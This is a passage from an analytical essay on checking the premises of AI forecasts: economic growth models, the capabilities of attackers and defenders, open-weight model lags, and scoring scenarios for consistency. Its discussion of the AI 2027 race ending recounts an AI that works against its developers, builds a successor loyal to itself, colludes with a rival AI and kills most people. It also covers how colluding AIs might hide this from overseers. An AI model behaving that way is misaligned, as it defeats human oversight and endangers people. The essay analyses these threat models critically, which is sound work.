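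These findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. An economist who studies the effects of GPT-4 and a researcher who studies full automation make different assumptions about AI. The survey gave all respondents the same assumptions, and their answers still differed widely. Two people who disagree about growth should first agree on a description of the AI, then see how much disagreement is left.

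The survey may still exaggerate how much of the disagreement is about economics. Each scenario combines coding, research and robotics, so two people who accept the rapid scenario could have different systems in mind. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that is slightly better than people and AI that makes them unnecessary. The survey displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the especially well-known group.

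### Is 3 to 5 percent growth too low?

A forecast of 3 to 5 percent growth can look incoherent if it assumes that AI surpasses people at most tasks, but the defence of such forecasts relies on AI not surpassing people at all tasks. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models of advanced AI found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automating research, because machines could then make more machines without waiting for more people.

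The defence starts from what economists call weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives the economist Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because one rubber seal failed. When every task in production is essential, one weak task can similarly limit the whole output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

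Weak links limit growth, but not necessarily to 5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a way to calculate the limit. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts, and all the workers move to the remaining 10 percent. Each remaining task then gets ten times as many workers. If no task can substitute for another, output rises tenfold, because it is limited by the tasks people still do.

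If tasks can partly substitute for each other, output rises further. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are zero for the unlimited tasks and 1/10 for the remaining tenth, so the average across all tasks is 0.01 and output rises 100-fold.

The table applies the same calculation to two cases and shows the extra growth if the change takes 25 years.

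| Share of tasks left to people | No substitution | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the output (2.8% a year) | 4 times (5.7% a year) |
| 10% | 10 times (9.6% a year) | 100 times (20% a year) |

If the displaced workers stay idle instead, output doesn't rise when tasks can't substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output still doubles if people keep half the tasks and rises tenfold if they keep a tenth, because unlimited AI does more of the automated tasks than the workers did.

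The economists' forecast can be checked against these figures. If growth would have been 2 percent a year without much AI, and it averages about 3.4 percent for 25 years in the rapid scenario, the economy ends up roughly 40 percent larger than it would have been. If all displaced workers have found new work, a gain that small means people still do about 70 percent of tasks in 2050, even with no substitution. At 5 percent growth, the economy ends up about twice as large as it would have been, and people still do about half of tasks.

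The economists' other answers don't contradict this. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for 2050 is that AI will assist with 62 percent of work hours, which is different from taking over the work. They expect 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force, compared with 58 percent in their overall forecast, so they don't expect most people to be idle.

So 3 to 5 percent growth is coherent, but only under a strong assumption about deployment, that people still do at least half of all tasks two decades after AI became better than them at most tasks. High costs could explain why people still do that much in 2030, because the scenario only requires AI to cost no more than people. High costs are a poor explanation for 2050. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the cost of computing halves about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall by a factor of 256 over 20 years.

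Slow diffusion, as with electricity in factories, is a better explanation. But the rapid scenario also includes AI that does years of research in months, and some of that research would presumably go into automating the remaining tasks. Anyone who defends the low forecast for 2050 should explain why that research would fail or why people would not use the results. Possible reasons include energy shortages, regulation and a preference for human workers. The forecast for 2025–2029 hardly needs defending, because the capabilities would arrive only at the end of that period.

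### Models in which growth explodes

Other economists have modelled what happens if automation is nearly complete. The cost estimates in Erdil and Besiroglu's review are now mainly of historical interest, but the review clearly explains how such automation could lead to explosive growth, defined as world output in one year exceeding its highest level in any earlier year by more than 30 percent. They thought there was about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100.

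A country can save part of its output to buy more machines, but not more workers. If AI can do people's work, the country can buy workers too, and use their output to buy still more. In one model, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI as productive as an average American worker costs less than about $15,000. The model's estimate of the actual cost was about $15,000, assuming AI software could be as efficient as the brain. On a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. These cost estimates exclude robots.

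Research strengthens the effect. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If doubling all the workers and machines also raises output by more than about 60 percent, each round of investment brings faster growth than the last. They thought regulation could delay this but was unlikely to prevent it, because a country that held back would give up so much money and military power.

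Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built a more detailed model, which *GATE* (2025) describes. In it, investment in chips and research increases the share of tasks AI can do, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips. Tasks are complements, so the tasks AI can't do limit how much the others add to output. Displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good, as in the example at the start of this section. The real outcome would probably be in between, with some people retraining and others unable to find work.

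*GATE* is a tool for comparing assumptions, many of which its users choose, but it assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. Anyone who cites its growth estimates should therefore list full automation as a premise, and someone who doubts that premise has no reason to accept the estimates. The estimates could also be too high because the model leaves out data shortages, or too low because it leaves out AI's effect on scientific research in other fields.

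Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that if firms had stopped automating tasks in 1950, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

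They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, though not until around 2060. Growth accelerates slowly in both cases because the last few tasks that still require humans limit it.

The 2.5 percent figure is based on the assumption that automation follows its historical pattern, so it does not show what would happen in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. An author could combine the two by adding that firms will be as slow to use this AI as they were to use earlier machines, but that is the premise in dispute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to weak links. Bayesian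 Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. It reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30 percent.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much earlier date. Its model combines the feedback loop in AI research with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Advances in one field also make research in other fields more productive. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

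Physical limits would stop any real economy well before that, so the result is best read as a sharp acceleration. Davidson and colleagues say bottlenecks do not change it, provided AI takes over tasks fast enough. This condition explains most of the gap between their date and Jones and Tonetti's 2060. Davidson and colleagues' model starts with software research already automated, while Jones and Tonetti's reaches that point at a pace based on past automation. A critic cannot use the later date to refute the earlier one without also arguing about how soon AI will automate software research.

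Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a separate objection to the standard models. They let any number of researchers work at once without running out of independent tasks, but many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The article still forecasts that automated research will lead to a technological explosion, though later than the models predict.

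Risk arguments can also depend on these growth premises. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) suggest that growth after full automation could approach 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical pace at which computing power has accumulated, assuming energy shortages do not prevent it. One of their reasons for expecting AI to take over important decisions is that slow human decision-making would hold back the economy, and competitors who removed humans from those decisions would win. That reason is much weaker if growth stays at 3 percent because people still do most of the work. An author who accepts the low growth forecast would need to rely on their other reason, that AI might seek control for its own purposes.

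### The effect on GDP so far

Karger and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that, as of early 2026, AI may already have been affecting some groups of workers, but its effect on the American economy as a whole was hard to separate from normal fluctuations. Over the five years to 2025, American GDP grew by about 2.4 percent a year and total factor productivity by about 1 percent. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

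Spending on AI could also raise GDP. Building data centres raises a country's GDP during construction, even if nobody ever finds a use for them. So growth during a building boom is weak evidence that AI is already automating much of the economy.

The lack of a clear effect so far is equally weak evidence that AI will never have a large one. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that AI assisted with 3.35 percent of American work hours in 2024. If labour is 60 percent of costs and AI cut the cost of those hours by a quarter, the total gain would be 0.5 percent. Even with three times as many hours, the gain would be 1.5 percent, spread over several years. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from normal changes in growth.

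The evidence about AI's effect on jobs is mixed. One study that Karger and colleagues describe found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

AI could become dangerous before it causes an economic boom. People who infer from the lack of a boom that AI is not yet powerful enough to be dangerous are assuming that a dangerous system would already have raised GDP. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. A business needs every essential task to go well, while someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one. For example, AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to GDP and still let a criminal hack the financial system.

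This asymmetry has limits, because an attack is also a series of tasks. A terrorist who gets a perfect virus design from AI still has to obtain the materials and grow the virus. If steps that people must carry out hold back a drug company that uses AI, an author has to explain why similar steps would not hold back the terrorist.

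## Checking who has the capabilities: attackers, defenders and rivals

The equal-treatment test is to ask, whenever an argument gives one actor a new capability, what the same advance gives everyone else by the same date. For example, an author might assume that AI speeds up a terrorist's research but leaves a drug company with the old delays. There may be a good reason for such a difference, but the author has to state it.

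"Everyone else" usually means attackers, defenders, rival developers and governments. There are many acceptable reasons why some of them might lack a capability that another actor has. A developer may not have released the system, a rival may lack the chips to run it, a hospital may need years to install it, or the AI itself may refuse to help. Assuming that everyone gets every capability at once would be just as careless as assuming, without a reason, that only one actor has it. In the earlier example of the gang that blacks out a city, this test shows that the argument assumes grid operators have not used similar AI to repair the flaws the gang exploits.

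### The catastrophic ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) suits the test because it spells out so many of its steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised their dates, but the test is about who has which capabilities. In the "race" ending, one of the scenario's two, almost everyone dies.

The fictional company OpenBrain leads the field, with its American rivals three to nine months behind. Chinese intelligence agencies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, builds on it. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has goals of its own. Researchers find signs that it is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, after hearing that a pause could let China take the lead.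 Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. DeepCent's own AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its country's leaders that the other country is building terrible weapons, so both governments give their AIs factories, robots and a role in the military. In 2029 a peace treaty replaces the two AIs with a single system, Consensus-1, which serves their interests, though both governments think it will serve their countries. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

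### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario greatly increases the leading AI's powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He calls this incompatible with the scenario's own infographic, which shows cancer and even ageing cured by 2029. He leaves aside the scenario's dates and whether superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default.

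He proposes defending against disease with cleaner indoor air, constant testing and stronger immune responses. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 overall, and estimates that this would stop even measles from spreading. Wide monitoring would also make it hard for a new disease to reach the whole world unnoticed. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably only partly succeed.

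He agrees that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would do well at first, but once everyone has one, software developers can find the bugs before they release their code. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. To protect people against persuasion, he wants them to have a loyal personal AI that checks what a stronger AI tells them. Politicians, civil servants and some programmers would need this most, since everything important in the scenario happens within about one election cycle.

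Buterin states three conditions for all this to work:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack all of their defences at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

### Collusion as the missing premise

In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), abramdemski replies that all these defences would have to come from AI, and that in the scenario the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defence threatened their plans, those AIs could fail to develop it or develop a poor version. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, writes "I don't see the contradiction". He imagines that during 2028 the leading AI companies buy up, join with or crush their competitors, so the AIs that cure diseases are the same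 ones that later attack.

The scope rule supports Kokotajlo, because "AI can cure ageing in 2029" and "people cannot stop a biological attack in 2030" are claims about different actors. Consensus-1 has a reason to supply cures, because they make people trust it, but no reason to supply a defence against itself. Buterin has therefore found a missing premise rather than a contradiction, namely that nobody outside the coalition has both an AI good enough to build the defences and the means to install them.

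The scenario supplies part of this by describing the pact between the two AIs and their capture of both governments and the media, which together rule out Buterin's third condition and much of his first. It doesn't account for the other American companies, which in August 2027 have half of the world's computing power for AI, compared with a fifth for OpenBrain. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the race ending doesn't really discuss what they do with it over the next three years, and that the mergers are his own reading of the story. Anyone who uses *AI 2027* as an argument should add the mergers to the list of premises and explain why investors, courts and allied governments would permit them.

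Without the pact, the scenario would also have conflicting assumptions about the size of OpenBrain's lead. The committee keeps using Agent-4 because DeepCent is close behind, which requires a small lead, but the takeover works because nobody can resist, which seems to need a large one. Fast research could reconcile the two. By September, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast, so two months of progress are worth more than eight years at the old pace. The scenario reconciles them through collusion, since the size of the lead doesn't matter if the runner-up joins the leader.

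Collusion is also the premise that the commenters dispute most. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and to divide the spoils. Fellow researcher Tom Davidson asks why none of them would side with people instead, since a single defector could expose all the others in return for a reward. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer a large enough reward. The commenter abramdemski suggests that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. That is a reason to expect the AIs to go wrong in similar ways, but each could still want the same resources for itself.

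They also disagree about whether the AIs could hide what they were doing. Davidson suggests that OpenBrain could ask human experts for the most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that people seldom agree on which projects are obviously worth doing, so an AI could fund many impressive defences and neglect the few that mattered. His reply seems right for the case he has in mind, a company whose leaders already trust the AI. He concedes that things would be different if the whole company distrusted it.

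Even if Buterin's defences work, they may prevent only a surprise attack. Kokotajlo gives the example of France, which could make its power grid impossible to hack and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He accepts that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. Davidson makes his best point by applying the equal-treatment test to the attacker. If factories and robots take years to build, a defender who is six months behind may still have time to respond. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too far behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need an AI that was really aligned with human interests, and he expects that making one would delay a company by more than three months.

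The AI Futures Project later explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, and one of them builds an AI loyal to people. Agent-4 escapes, allies with the Chinese AI and arms itself, but the two AIs cannot win. They settle for three quarters of the universe beyond Earth, and humanity survives. The story shows that the group considers the lead important, but it is weak evidence of how important, because the author also made alignment (getting an AI to have the goals people intended) slightly easier and the government more competent. Isolating the lead's effect would require a version that changes nothing else.

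### Does defence keep pace?

The same test applies to people who expect defenders to cope. They usually point out, correctly, that defenders can use AI too. But patches, air filters and vaccines protect nobody until they are in place, so their argument depends on how quickly defenders can deploy them, as Narayanan and Kapoor's did.

Buterin's figures depend heavily on that speed. His factor of 18 assumes the measures are in place everywhere. If they cover only half of the places where people infect each other, and nothing changes in the other half, total transmission falls by a factor of about 1.9, which would not stop measles.

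Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then. This is a mostly fair reply to *AI 2027*, because it takes the speed of construction from the scenario itself. The comparison is imperfect because the scenario's factories go up first in special zones where governments have waived the usual rules, while filters have to go into homes and offices that people are using. The answer also depends on whose side the second-strongest AI is on. Someone who expects slow AI progress can't use this answer, because without robot factories, filters go in at the speed of ordinary building work.

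Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI threatens human survival, raises a similar problem about persuasion in the same discussion. He asks why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had already built one that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. This is only one example, and a company could still build such a tool. But it shows that even when AI could defend us against a harm, people may not deploy the defence before the harm begins.

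Defenders have some of their best conditions in software, because a fix can reach every user over the internet. In October 2026, they had to rush out a fix for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among a series of flaws discovered by AI. News of them leaked before the fix was ready. The PHP team released emergency updates on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the mass patching that followed around the world. Some site owners took their sites offline until they could update.

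Some attackers acted before the fix was available. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoy servers received the first request resembling an attack about sixteen hours before the update came out. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a round-up of reports, quotes Amazon's finding of an attempt on 17 October, four days before the update. But the expected wave of attacks did not come in the first days. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October, and by December Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

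The case contradicts the premise that defenders who use AI will have a fix in place before anyone attacks. It also counts against the premise that a leaked flaw in widely used software leads straight to disaster, because there were no mass attacks. It is harder to say why there were none. Site owners may have patched quickly enough, or the flaws may have been difficult to exploit on a large scale. Only the first explanation supports the claim that defence keeps pace with attack.

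PHP was also a favourable case for patching. One team maintains the language, hosting companies can update many sites for their customers, and the story was widely reported. An obscure flaw in a hospital scanner would get much less attention, and the hospital might have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

A fix can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Epoch AI researchers tested this with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the developers had published the fixes but before users received them. AI might also shorten this delay by testing and releasing updates faster. But a claim that AI helps both sides find flaws covers only the first step, and the equal-treatment test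 has to cover every step until the fix reaches the user's computer.

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and trusted users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and weak safeguards. (They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but they acknowledge that the model helps defenders as well.)

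Whether five months is enough depends on the slowest step. If finding and fixing the flaws takes two months, a company that installs the fixes within another two is ready one month before attackers get a comparable model. But a hospital that needs a year to install them is exposed for nine months. A head start for defenders across the economy may therefore not protect the organisation in the threat model.

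### How large the leads are now

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is the easiest lead to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its developer released the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any such estimate depends partly on when it is made.

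The gap between open and closed models also depends on the ability being measured. For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index and finds a gap of six to seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen. An argument about hackers should therefore use the cybersecurity figure, and an author who picks the three-month figure because it is more alarming needs to justify the choice.

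These figures compare public releases, so they don't measure the lead that matters for a takeover from inside a laboratory. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company keeps a model private for four months and the public is three months behind its releases, its real lead over the public is seven months. Open-weight developers may also hold models back, which would narrow the gap between the laboratories.

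The open-weight figures do affect one premise of *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that open models do not restrain the leading AI because they are a year or two behind and the leap to superintelligence takes only about a year. He presented this gap as a fact about the world in 2025. By Raschka's measure, his estimate was already too large, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

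If the gap were three months, the public would have something like September's Agent-4 when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027; if it were one to two years, they would have a model from 2025 or 2026. But the gap might not stay at three months, because OpenBrain keeps its best systems private and open-weight developers would need enough chips to speed up their own research as much as OpenBrain does. Alexander's conclusion may therefore still hold, but with a new premise that the gap widens during takeoff. A public model as capable as Agent-4 would also have to behave better than Agent-4 to be useful for defence.

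### How large a lead each threat needs

Takeover stories and stories about reckless competition require leads of different sizes, as described in the first section. The table adds other common threats and shows what an author could assume instead if the lead is the wrong size.

| Threat | Lead it needs | Premise that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI or company overpowers everyone else | Large, counted in research progress rather than months | The closest rivals collude with the leader |
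| One country dominates because it gets AGI first | Large enough to produce better weapons before others catch up | Rivals have the AI but are slow to make military use of it |
| Companies neglect safety to stay ahead | Small | The leader wrongly believes that rivals are close |
| A small group attacks with an open-weight model | Short enough that the model arrives before defenders have installed their fixes | The group steals or rents a leading model |
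| Several AIs collude against people | Small among the AIs, so that none can win alone | The AIs can enforce a bargain after one pulls ahead |

The lead has opposite effects in the first and fourth rows. If open-weight models fall further behind, defenders get more time to prepare for criminals, but fewer people have an AI that could help them resist the leader. Buterin concludes that opposing open-weight models becomes riskier if one dominant AI is the main danger, and Kokotajlo agrees.

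An author can still worry about both threats. Misuse depends on whether a model is capable enough to do harm, even if much better ones exist, while a takeover depends on how far ahead the leader is. A three-month lag could be too short for a hospital that needs a year to install its fixes. It could also be too long for anyone trying to restrain an AI whose research runs 50 times as fast, because the AI would make more than twelve years of progress in that time. Only the second claim needs a fast takeoff, so the author has to include the takeoff among the premises. But the author cannot assume both that criminals have a model as good as the laboratory's best and that nobody outside the laboratory has anything close to it at the same date.

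## Scoring whole scenarios for consistency

Most of the checks so far compare two assumptions at a time, and a scenario can pass all of them but still be inconsistent as a whole. Take a scenario with a fast takeoff, wide deployment of AI, high economic growth and a large lead for one developer. Any two of these could be true together. But a fast takeoff leaves little time for deployment, and a developer with a large lead may keep its best system to itself. High growth would encourage more firms to adopt AI, which might make up for one of these obstacles but not both. To judge whether wide deployment is still plausible, someone has to weigh everything that affects it at once.

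Scenario planners have two common methods for checking whether a scenario's assumptions are consistent. Morphological analysis lists every combination of assumptions and removes the contradictory ones. Cross-impact balance adds up how strongly the assumptions in a scenario support or oppose each other.

### Striking out contradictions

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) describes the three steps of morphological analysis. The analyst states the question, makes a table of the important factors and the options for each, and removes the combinations that contradict themselves. Haqq-Misra and colleagues used the method to imagine human civilisation a thousand years from now, to give astronomers a better idea of what to look for on other planets. One of their tables has two types of economy, four types of government and two types of society, which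 makes 16 combinations.

The AI scenario above is also one of 16 combinations if takeoff can be fast or slow, deployment wide or narrow, growth high or normal, and the lead large or small. An analyst might decide that growth can't be high while deployment is narrow, and that the lead can't be small if takeoff is fast. Each rule removes four combinations, and one combination breaks both rules, so nine are left. The scenario with a fast takeoff, wide deployment, high growth and a large lead is among the nine because it breaks neither rule.

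An analyst can also strike out a set of three assumptions, which would deal with the earlier example of attackers and defenders who have the same model. But morphological analysis either keeps a combination or strikes it out, so it suits incompatible assumptions better than those in tension. Striking out every pair in tension removes futures that could happen, but striking out only real contradictions leaves many far-fetched combinations. Haqq-Misra and colleagues remove unlikely combinations as well as impossible ones, so their final ten scenarios depend partly on which combinations they judged too unlikely to keep.

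### Adding up the support for each assumption

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance in 2001 as an alternative to older methods that put experts' rough judgements through complex calculations. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the mathematics. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the scenario's other states. The scenario is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total. In symbols, for every factor j and every alternative state l of that factor:

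Σᵢ C(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ, l)

Here zⱼ is the state of factor j in the scenario, C(zᵢ, l) is the score for the effect of state zᵢ on state l, and each sum covers every factor i except j.

The next table gives scores for the four AI factors. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns. The scores are illustrative, but their directions follow from the checks above.

| Effect of | on fast takeoff | on wide deployment | on high growth | on large lead |
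|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | – | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Wide deployment | 0 | – | +2 | −1 |
| High growth | +1 | +1 | – | 0 |
| Large lead | +1 | −1 | 0 | – |

Replacing a state with its opposite reverses the sign of the score. For example, a fast takeoff gives −2 to a small lead, and a slow takeoff gives −2 to a large one. The states need definitions before anyone scores them, because the +2 in the first row is only plausible for a lead measured in research progress rather than in months.

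In the scenario with a fast takeoff, wide deployment, high growth and a large lead, wide deployment gets −1 from the takeoff, +1 from growth and −1 from the lead, for a total of −1. Narrow deployment totals +1, so the scenario fails the consistency check. High growth would have offset the fast takeoff or the large lead alone.

Because opposite states have opposite totals in this example, a scenario passes if none of its states has a negative total. Only two of the 16 scenarios pass. The table shows their totals and those of the scenario that failed.

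| Scenario | Takeoff | Deployment | Growth | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, narrow, normal, large | 0 | +3 | +2 | +3 | Passes |
| Slow, wide, high, small | 0 | +3 | +2 | +3 | Passes |
| Fast, wide, high, large | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | Fails on deployment |

In both scenarios that pass, the effects of growth and the lead on takeoff cancel out, so the opposite takeoff speed has just as much support. The rule excludes a scenario only if an alternative has more support. Weimer-Jehle calls such scenarios marginally consistent.

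In the first of the two scenarios, a laboratory pulls far ahead while the economy hardly changes, which fits a takeover from inside a laboratory. In the second, AI spreads through the economy while several developers stay about level with each other, which fits mass job loss. Given these scores, someone who worries about both threats should treat them as separate cases.

The totals also show how much an author would have to change. Suppose an author drops wide deployment from the failed scenario and keeps everything else. High growth then gets −2 from narrow deployment, so the new scenario fails too. If the author also drops high growth, the result is the first scenario in the table, which is consistent. Weimer-Jehle calls this step-by-step adjustment succession. It does not always end in a consistent scenario, because the changes can lead back to an earlier scenario and repeat.

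Cross-impact balance can also reveal connections that nobody entered in the table. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people may agree with a statement, disagree with it or have no opinion, and they influence some of the others. Only two of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

### How much a single score can matter

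Someone who thinks very capable AI would speed up its own deployment might object to the −1 from fast takeoff to wide deployment. If that score is zero, two opposite scenarios pass: one with a fast takeoff, wide deployment, high growth and a large lead, and one with a slow takeoff, narrow deployment, normal growth and a small lead. The two sides can then argue about that one effect instead of the whole scenario.

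Consistent scenarios come in mirror-image pairs here only because we assume that opposite states reverse the signs. This is a strong assumption. A fast takeoff might turn a small lead into a large one even if a slow takeoff does nothing to shrink a large lead. If a slow takeoff had no effect on the lead and the other scores in the table stayed the same, a third scenario would pass, with a slow takeoff, narrow deployment, normal growth and a large lead. Experts in a real study should therefore score each state separately.

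An analyst can test how fragile the result is by changing one score at a time. Each of the example's twelve effects, including the zeros, could be one point higher or lower, which makes 24 possible changes. Fifteen of them leave the same two scenarios. Three admit the scenario with a fast takeoff, wide deployment, high growth and a large lead, along with its mirror image. Another three admit the same scenario but with a small lead, along with its mirror image. The last three leave no consistent scenario, as happens when high growth gives fast takeoff +2 instead of +1.

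Nine of the 24 changes therefore alter the answer, and few experts could say with confidence whether an effect deserves a 1 or a 2. The answer depends on how large the effects on a factor are relative to each other. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it, so an expert can use stronger numbers throughout without affecting the result.

Adding up scores can also hide a contradiction, which striking out pairs does not do. If an expert scores a contradiction between two assumptions as −3, but two other assumptions each give +2, the total is +1 and the contradiction may go unnoticed. Analysts should therefore strike out real contradictions first and use scores only for the tensions that remain.

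### What the climate scenarios revealed

Climate researchers have applied cross-impact balance to scenarios already in wide use. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) tested the scenarios in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Those scenarios follow four main storylines about how the world could develop, which varied widely in internal consistency.

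Schweizer and Kriegler also used the method to construct a very large number of other combinations and rank them by consistency. They found that the IPCC's set underrepresented storylines with highly carbon-intensive development. This is the more important result, because it shows that a consistency test can reveal dangerous futures missing from a set of scenarios, as well as remove inconsistent ones. Anyone who tests AI scenarios should likewise score every combination, since the published scenarios may leave out others that are just as consistent.

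The result has the same weakness as the AI example. It depends on judgements about how the factors affect each other, so a storyline may score low only because those judgements are wrong. Climate researchers now also compare scenarios with outside evidence. The IAMC, a consortium of research groups that model climate and energy policy, fails any scenario whose figures for past carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry differ from the historical record by more than 20 percent. AI scenarios need the same check. For example, a scenario that puts the best open-weight models two years behind the best closed ones in December 2026 has already failed, because Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

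For future years, the IAMC grades its concerns as medium or high instead of rejecting scenarios. Its concern is high if a scenario's nuclear capacity in 2030 is more than 10 percent above the highest official estimate, though it accepts that such growth is not strictly impossible. It grades sustainability separately, because an undesirable scenario can still happen. Even these thresholds can mislead, and the IAMC had to relax its solar test for several models because their reported solar capacity was too low for the electricity it was supposed to generate.

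### AI scenario projects

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to develop a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether there is a binding international agreement. Each factor is either true or false, which makes 512 combinations. The team ruled out combinations that contained certain pairs or triplets of assumptions, grouped the rest into about ten types of scenario, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. According to the think tank, the British government's AI scenarios for 2030 also used morphological analysis.

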